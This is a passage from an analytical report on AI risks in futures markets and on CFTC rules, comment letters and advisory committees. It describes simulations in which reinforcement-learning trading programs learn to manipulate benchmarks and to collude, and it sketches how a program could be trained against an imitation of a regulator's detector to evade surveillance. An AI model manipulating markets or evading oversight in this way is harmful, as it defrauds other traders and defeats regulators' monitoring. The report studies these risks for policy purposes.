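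The researchers then showed every model eight comments in each round, all saying that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. In markets made up only of language models, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. Only 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders moved the price towards the true value, compared with 100% when the comments were mixed. This was a harsh test, closer to a coordinated attack than to an ordinary day's news, because the comments all agreed and told the models to trade on the lower figure.

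Ross and colleagues also asked seven models how they would trade in 64 situations. They removed the part of each answer that the gap between price and value could explain, then measured how similar the models were in what remained. More capable models gave more similar answers by this measure. The comparison used 21 pairs of models, but each model appears in six pairs, so the result is weaker evidence than 21 independent observations would be.

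Their estimates imply an average correlation of about 0.5 between the remainders. With that correlation, the 20 wheat firms' total orders would have a standard deviation of about 1,420 contracts, much closer to 1,800 than to 447. Models from the same company were not significantly more alike than models from different companies. Adding a second supplier may therefore protect a firm against an outage but do little to make its trades differ from other firms' trades.

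Similarly, a study cited in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) found that ten language-model forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. By contrast, *Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) found that language models held differing beliefs when deciding whether to withdraw money from a fund. The investors that withdrew excessively when there was a risk of default used Q-learning, in which a program learns the value of each action by trial and error.

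The evidence therefore supports the committee's concern about similar data more strongly than a general claim that AI will herd. This evidence comes almost entirely from language models that make trading decisions themselves. The FMSB's members instead described AI forecasts that feed conventional code, and none of these studies measured how similar those forecasts are.

### Manipulation that an algorithm learns

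In January 2024 Michael Wellman showed the committee a trading strategy that had learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, although its designer had not directed it to. The strategy came from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and comes to favour those that bring higher rewards.

A benchmark is a published figure, such as the average price of a day's trades, that other contracts use to determine payments. Suppose a fund holds a swap that pays it $20,000 for every cent by which the day's average wheat price rises. The fund buys 50 futures contracts at 1 cent a bushel more than they are worth and loses $2,500. If the purchases raise the average by half a cent, the swap pays $10,000, and the fund gains $7,500 overall. A trading program rewarded for total profit could discover this strategy by accident and repeat it without representing what a benchmark is for.

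Shearer and Rauterberg studied benchmark manipulation in a simulated market in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (2022), after modelling the problem with Wellman in *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation*. In the 2022 simulation, one trader, the manipulator, held outside contracts whose value depended on the benchmark, while many background traders had no stake in it. The researchers tested both simple fixed strategies for the manipulator and strategies learned through deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks. The manipulator made less from its trades in the market but gained significantly from the benchmark. The traders' combined gains from trading fell, and under natural assumptions anyone on the other side of the manipulator's outside contracts also lost.

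The result is easier to explain than the committee's description might suggest. Nobody told the program to manipulate the benchmark, but the researchers tied its reward to the benchmark. People with a similar stake in Libor, a benchmark interest rate, manipulated it without AI. However the law treats manipulation that no person intended, a firm can reduce the danger by training its trading program only on the cost of its trades and keeping the firm's other contracts out of the reward.

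That precaution is incomplete, because manipulation might be profitable in some markets even without outside contracts. Suppose each order moves the price by the square root of its size, in cents. Four purchases of one contract raise the price by 4 cents in total, but one sale of four contracts lowers it by only 2. If every order trades halfway between the prices before and after it, the trader buys at an average of 2 cents above the starting price and sells at 3 cents above it. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) established that manipulative strategies exist in a more realistic model of this kind, which also includes the cost to the trader of each order's temporary effect on the price.

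Algorithms can also learn to collude. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated trading programs that use reinforcement learning. According to Hansen and Lee, the programs coordinated their trades and earned more than they would have by competing.

Two funds can sometimes each make more money by buying less. Suppose both know that wheat priced at $6.00 is really worth $6.10, and every 25 contracts they buy raise the price by 1 cent. If each buys 100 contracts, both pay $6.08 and make $10,000. If each buys 50, both pay $6.04 and make $15,000. Either fund could make $20,000 today by buying 100 while the other buys 50, but if the other then buys 100 every day, both go back to making $10,000. Programs that trade against each other thousands of times could learn to buy less without exchanging a message. The price would then stop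 at $6.04 instead of $6.08, and a farmer selling that day would get 4 cents less per bushel.

The benchmark manipulator can act alone, so a surveillance team could look for one firm whose losing trades match its outside contracts. Collusion of this kind produces no such losses, and each fund's orders look cautious when examined separately.

None of these simulations shows how often such things happen in real markets. Shearer and Rauterberg's background traders followed fixed rules and couldn't learn that someone was regularly overpaying. Real traders would notice and sell to the fund at the inflated price, which would make the manipulation more expensive. Learning by trial and error also takes many attempts, and in a live market each failure costs money. A firm can train its program in a simulator first, but a strategy that works there may fail against people and programs that adapt.

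The committee adds that regulators could use machine learning to detect manipulation, and that manipulators could use the same methods to avoid detection. For instance, a trader could build an imitation of the regulator's detector and train a trading program with a penalty for each alert it set off. The program would learn which profitable trades the imitation missed, though the real detector might still catch them.

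## Whether existing rules already cover these risks

The CFTC's rules already require brokers, swap dealers, exchanges and clearinghouses to manage the risks of their business, but these rules are general and leave unclear how far they apply to AI. On 25 January 2024 the CFTC (2024) asked the public how firms in its markets use AI and what risks this creates, partly to help staff decide whether to write new guidance or rules. It received 26 responses, according to *CFTC staff takes a measured first step in artificial intelligence* by the law firm K&L Gates. Two letters, both dated 24 April 2024, gave nearly opposite answers, and the CFTC Technology Advisory Committee adopted a third position eight days later.

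### The case for the rules as they are

FIA, CME Group and ICE (2024), the futures industry's main trade body and two large exchange operators, asked the CFTC to regulate how firms use AI rather than the technology itself. If a broker uses AI to transcribe phone orders, for example, the CFTC should start from its record-keeping rules. Those rules apply whether a clerk or a machine transcribes the orders, and a broker can't avoid them by calling its software something other than AI.

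Two episodes from the CFTC's history support this view. In 2015 the agency proposed rules for automated trading, which required it to define the term. It revised the proposal in 2016 and withdrew it in 2020 in favour of general principles for the risks of electronic trading. Until 2017 its record-keeping rules also referred to microfiche, a type of film that firms had long since stopped using to store documents. The three organisations expect a definition of AI to be very hard to write, and any rule built on it to go out of date quickly. They also want each firm to choose controls that suit its size and business, including whether to appoint an executive to oversee AI.

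The argument about definitions is strong, but the CFTC has regulated at least one technology by name. Regulation 1.11, its risk management rule for futures brokers, requires policies for testing and supervising "automated trading programs". The three organisations also say only that existing rules "likely" address the risks, without going through the rules to check.

Kristin Johnson, then a CFTC commissioner, partly agreed with them. In *Statement Of CFTC Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson*, Johnson (2024) quoted their letter and favoured technology-neutral principles. A subcommittee she sponsored planned to rely on existing rules and consider new ones only where those fell short. But she wanted heavier penalties for people who deliberately use AI for fraud or manipulation. She cited a Justice Department official who had compared using AI in a crime to using a gun, which brings a longer sentence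 because it makes the crime more dangerous.

Making a penalty depend on whether the offender used AI would depart from technology-neutral regulation and require a definition of AI. Such a penalty may also be unnecessary because, as Johnson noted, the law already ties penalties to the gravity of the offence. It covers only intentional misuse, so it would not apply to a firm whose trading program had learned on its own to manipulate a benchmark.

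### The case for duties specific to AI

Better Markets (2024) asked for explicit duties that apply before anything goes wrong. Firms would have to test AI systems before launch, monitor them afterwards, and tell regulators and clients when something fails. Cantrell Dumas, who helped write the committee's report, signed Better Markets' letter.

The case rests largely on the opacity of AI systems. If nobody can follow how a system reached a decision, a regulator will struggle to tell whether the firm broke a rule or what caused the harm. Better Markets adds that warning customers about the risks is not enough, because disclosure has a poor record of protecting investors in complex technical matters.

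Suppose a broker's chatbot gives the miller the wrong deadline for posting her margin. Under a general duty to manage risk, the broker might have to answer for the mistake after she has lost her position. Under the duties Better Markets proposes, the broker would have had to test the chatbot before launch. It would also have to report the error, and the CFTC could then warn other brokers that use the same model.

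Better Markets also wants tougher sanctions and far more money and expertise for regulators. It points out that JPMorgan Chase, a major CFTC registrant, reportedly spent $15 billion on technology and data in 2023.

Better Markets disagrees with the industry about how to define AI. It supports the definition in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which matches the statutory definition that the committee uses. This definition is too broad for the duties Better Markets wants to attach to it. A margin formula with five inputs makes a prediction, so a broker would have to put it through the same mandatory testing as a neural network unless the rule exempted low-risk systems. Better Markets proposes no such exemption, and it doesn't say what a system must do to pass the tests.

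Knight Capital's loss supports part of each side's argument. Knight had not properly retested the old code that its new orders switched on, and a duty to test before launch is meant to catch that kind of fault. But the router wasn't AI, so a duty that applied only to AI might not have covered it.

The Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy (IATP), which also had a seat on the subcommittee, wrote to the CFTC on the same day as Better Markets. IATP (2024) said that part of its letter summarised contributions that the committee's paper had left out or scaled down, so at least one contributor had wanted a fuller report.

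### What the rules reach

The CFTC Technology Advisory Committee went through the main rules one by one, which neither letter did. Futures commission merchants and swap dealers must each have a risk management programme that includes written policies, regular reports to regulators, and a risk unit with qualified staff who are independent of the business unit. Exchanges, clearinghouses and data repositories have more freedom. They must follow "core principles", including one on their automated systems, called System Safeguards.

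| Rule | Who must follow it | What it requires | AI risks it plausibly covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation 1.11 | Futures commission merchants | Managing "technological" risks; policies for using, testing and supervising automated trading programs | Faulty trading programs; errors in systems that set margin or track customers' money |
| Regulation 23.600 | Swap dealers | Secure, reliable information systems that are independent of the business unit; prompt correction of faults; reconciliation of data; control of risks from new products and trading | Bad data; opacity; bias in favour of the business unit; trading that AI directs or advises |
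| System Safeguards | Exchanges, clearinghouses and data repositories | Controls that protect the reliability, security and capacity of systems and the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data | Bad data; overfitting; hallucination; opacity |

The committee hedges these readings with words such as "presumably" and "arguably", and its legal analysis cites no case in which the CFTC applied the rules to AI. The readings are most convincing for plain malfunctions. For example, a trading program that floods the market with mistaken orders is a technological risk on any reading of Regulation 1.11.

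They are least convincing for explainability. A swap dealer's margin model could be secure, run on correct data and forecast losses well, yet its staff might still not know why a client's margin had doubled. The dealer could reasonably claim that its system was reliable. Hallucination falls in between. A clearinghouse whose AI writes false trades into its records has clearly failed to protect the integrity of its data, but a chatbot's wrong answer to a customer is less clearly the same kind of failure.

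The committee says the rules do not clearly cover bias embedded in training data or reliance on AI companies outside the CFTC's jurisdiction. It also says the rule for futures brokers leaves many AI-specific risks unaddressed, but thinks the rule for swap dealers covers "many if not all" areas of AI risk. If the committee is right, the same model could face closer scrutiny at a swap dealer than at a futures broker.

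The committee's legal analysis has further gaps. It does not cover the rules for managed funds and trading advisers, although the committee counts both among registered firms. It also leaves out risks that arise across firms, since all three rules require each firm to manage its own risks. Twenty brokers could comply fully with Regulation 1.11 and still double their customers' margins on the same morning because their models react alike.

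### Governance before lists

The simplest fix would be to add the missing risks to the lists that firms' risk programmes must consider. The committee saw some merit in this. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that develops technical standards, advises firms to handle AI risks within their wider risk management. But the committee also called advanced AI "a novel and unique source of risk" and thought that applying longer lists would be harder than it looks.

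One difficulty is keeping risk staff independent. A broker has to keep its risk unit separate from its business unit, which has a reason to prefer low margins. But to judge a new margin model, the broker needs people who understand the software, the wheat market, the rules and the customers, and some of them work for the business unit. If salespeople make up half of the team that approves the model, they can press for lower margins.

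A firm also couldn't tell from a longer list where to put human oversight. A person could check the training data, sign off on the finished model, monitor it in use or approve each change in margin. These jobs require different skills, and the committee expected the right choice to vary with the firm and the use.

A rule could require a small broker to manage the risk of relying on an AI supplier, but the broker may have little bargaining power. A large supplier can refuse to answer questions about its data, and losing one broker would barely affect its business.

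The committee therefore recommended that, at least at first, the CFTC set standards for how firms govern AI and leave the lists unchanged. The CFTC would base the standards on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide published in January 2023, which starts with governance and then has firms map, measure and manage their risks. For governance, a broker with a margin model might name a person who understands the model and has the authority to switch it off. The broker would then map the risks by recording whose margins the model sets and where its data come from, measure them by comparing the model's forecasts with later price moves, and manage them by, say, returning to a simple formula when the errors grow. The committee also wanted staff who work closely with a system to have a clear way to report problems, and firms to prepare for disruption at a critical supplier.

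These difficulties show that a list isn't enough, but they don't show that it would do harm. The CFTC could tell firms to consider bias in training data now and write governance standards later. Those standards wouldn't remove the difficulties either. A broker with an excellent AI policy still can't force a supplier to disclose anything, though a supplier might agree to if every broker had to ask for the same information. The committee suggests elsewhere in the report that the CFTC may need rules or guidance that give firms enough access to a supplier's model to manage their own data, while protecting the supplier's intellectual property.

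The industry and the committee are closer on governance than their general positions suggest, and much of their disagreement is over whether NIST's framework should be mandatory for firms. Both speak well of the framework. FIA, CME Group and ICE see it as a voluntary, flexible guide that helps firms set their own practices, while the committee raises the possibility of a CFTC rule to implement it.

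The report ends with five recommendations. The CFTC should hold a public roundtable and ask firms directly about their AI; consider a risk management framework based on NIST's; list its existing rules and look for gaps; align its policies with those of other agencies, such as the SEC and the Treasury; and join wider discussions of AI while building its own expertise.

### The staff advisory and the new committee

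The CFTC's staff took a position close to the industry's. In an advisory of 5 December, four divisions of the CFTC (2024) reminded firms that existing law applies to AI, whether they build a system themselves or buy it. An exchange that uses AI to predict orders and reserve computing power for them, for example, must still run an open and competitive market. A swap dealer that uses AI to help collect margin must confirm that the system works adequately. A fund that uses generative AI to update a disclosure document must still follow the rules for such documents.

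Staff also reminded clearinghouses that they remain responsible for work they outsource. This partly addresses the gap over suppliers, because a clearinghouse can't excuse a failure by blaming an AI company. But it doesn't help the clearinghouse find out how the company's model works.

The advisory created no binding rules and gave only the views of staff, who left open the possibility of recommending new regulations later. Behnam (2024), in *Statement of Chairman Rostin Behnam on the Staff Advisory*, called it "a measured first step". The advisory provides part of the inventory described in the committee's third recommendation, but staff did not look for gaps. They also did not discuss bias, hallucination or the danger that many firms will trade alike.

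On 12 January 2026 the CFTC's new chairman, Michael Selig, renamed the Technology Advisory Committee the Innovation Advisory Committee, and a month later the CFTC announced its 35 members, according to Charltons Quantum's *US CFTC Launches Innovation Advisory Committee and Appoints 35 Member Panel*. They included the heads of the crypto companies Coinbase and Ripple. Bloomberg Government's *Crypto, Prediction Market Chiefs Gain Sway as CFTC Advisers* reports that some members led companies with business pending before the CFTC, and that Selig was then the only commissioner, with four seats vacant.

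The renamed committee first met on 20 August 2026 and discussed crypto assets, AI and prediction markets, as the law firm Cooley reported in *CFTC's Innovation Advisory Committee Holds Inaugural Meeting* (2026). According to John Lothian News, Don Wilson, founder of the trading firm DRW, urged the government to let AI laboratories release their newest models as soon as they can, and said this would reduce the risk of hacking. The 2024 report had emphasized controls inside the firms that use AI models.

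### Who answers for an agent's trades

In March 2026 Selig set up an Innovation Task Force to help develop rules for three areas, including AI and autonomous systems, as the law firm Orrick reported in *CFTC chair announces formation of Innovation Task Force* (2026). In April the CFTC (2026) named the task force's members, who came from the agency's own divisions and the private sector and were led by Michael Passalacqua. In September the CFTC announced that the task force would host "a series of public roundtables", the first on 28 October.

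The agency called that first forum "Super Intelligence". *CFTC Innovation Task Force Unveils Agenda for Inaugural Frontier Forum* (2026) says the aims were to discuss how firms are using such systems, how they will affect US markets, and how the CFTC can encourage responsible adoption while protecting market participants. One of the two sessions was about whether and how the CFTC's rules apply when autonomous agents trade for people or firms, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026).

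At the forum, Selig gave the example of a refrigerator that stakes Ether and puts the rewards towards groceries. Staking means locking up cryptocurrency to help run its network in return for a payment. EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026) reports that he used the example to ask whether the developer of such a program must register with the CFTC, who is responsible for what the program does, and how a regulator could find the customer behind its trades. Selig noted that the current framework assumes regulators can identify each participant and its role. He also thought that agents could give small traders the kind of risk management that institutions have, but that agents built on similar models might trade alike.

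Suppose the miller asks an agent to protect her against a rise in wheat prices, and it buys 40 contracts when she needs four. If it trades through her broker, the existing rules cover much of the risk. The contracts are in her account, so she owes the margin, and the broker must manage the risk that she can't pay. But if the agent holds its own digital assets and trades on a venue that needs no broker, there may be no one involved who has duties under Regulation 1.11.

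This case is harder for the industry's position than an opaque margin model is. Even a rule that doesn't mention a technology has to apply to someone, and the CFTC's rules mostly apply to particular kinds of firm. The duties that Better Markets proposes have the same weakness. Requiring the agent's developer to register would make someone responsible, but a developer with thousands of customers may know nothing about any one customer's trades. Holding the customer responsible is simpler, but the miller would then be liable for a fault she had no way to find.

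Selig promised a "grounded" approach to agents that is mindful of the risks, according to Law360.

The forum came almost 30 months after the committee asked for a public roundtable, and it only partly matches that request. The committee wanted the roundtable to cover human oversight, acceptable uses of training data, and best practices, so that the CFTC would know how firms use AI before it set standards. The forum's session on agents relates to human oversight, but its stated aims do not mention training data.

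There is little sign that the CFTC held such a roundtable earlier. Staff said their 2024 advisory drew on public comments, talks with firms and regulators, and material from advisory committees, but they did not mention a public roundtable. The subcommittee Johnson sponsored did stream a meeting with industry experts, regulators and academics on 15 March 2024, but that was before the report came out.

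A forum also can't fulfill the other half of the first recommendation, that staff question firms directly. Johnson's subcommittee had planned a template for a survey of firms' use of AI, which the CFTC could build from the questionnaires it already sends for annual examinations. Such a survey could show how many brokers depend on the same AI company, which no broker can learn by examining its own systems.
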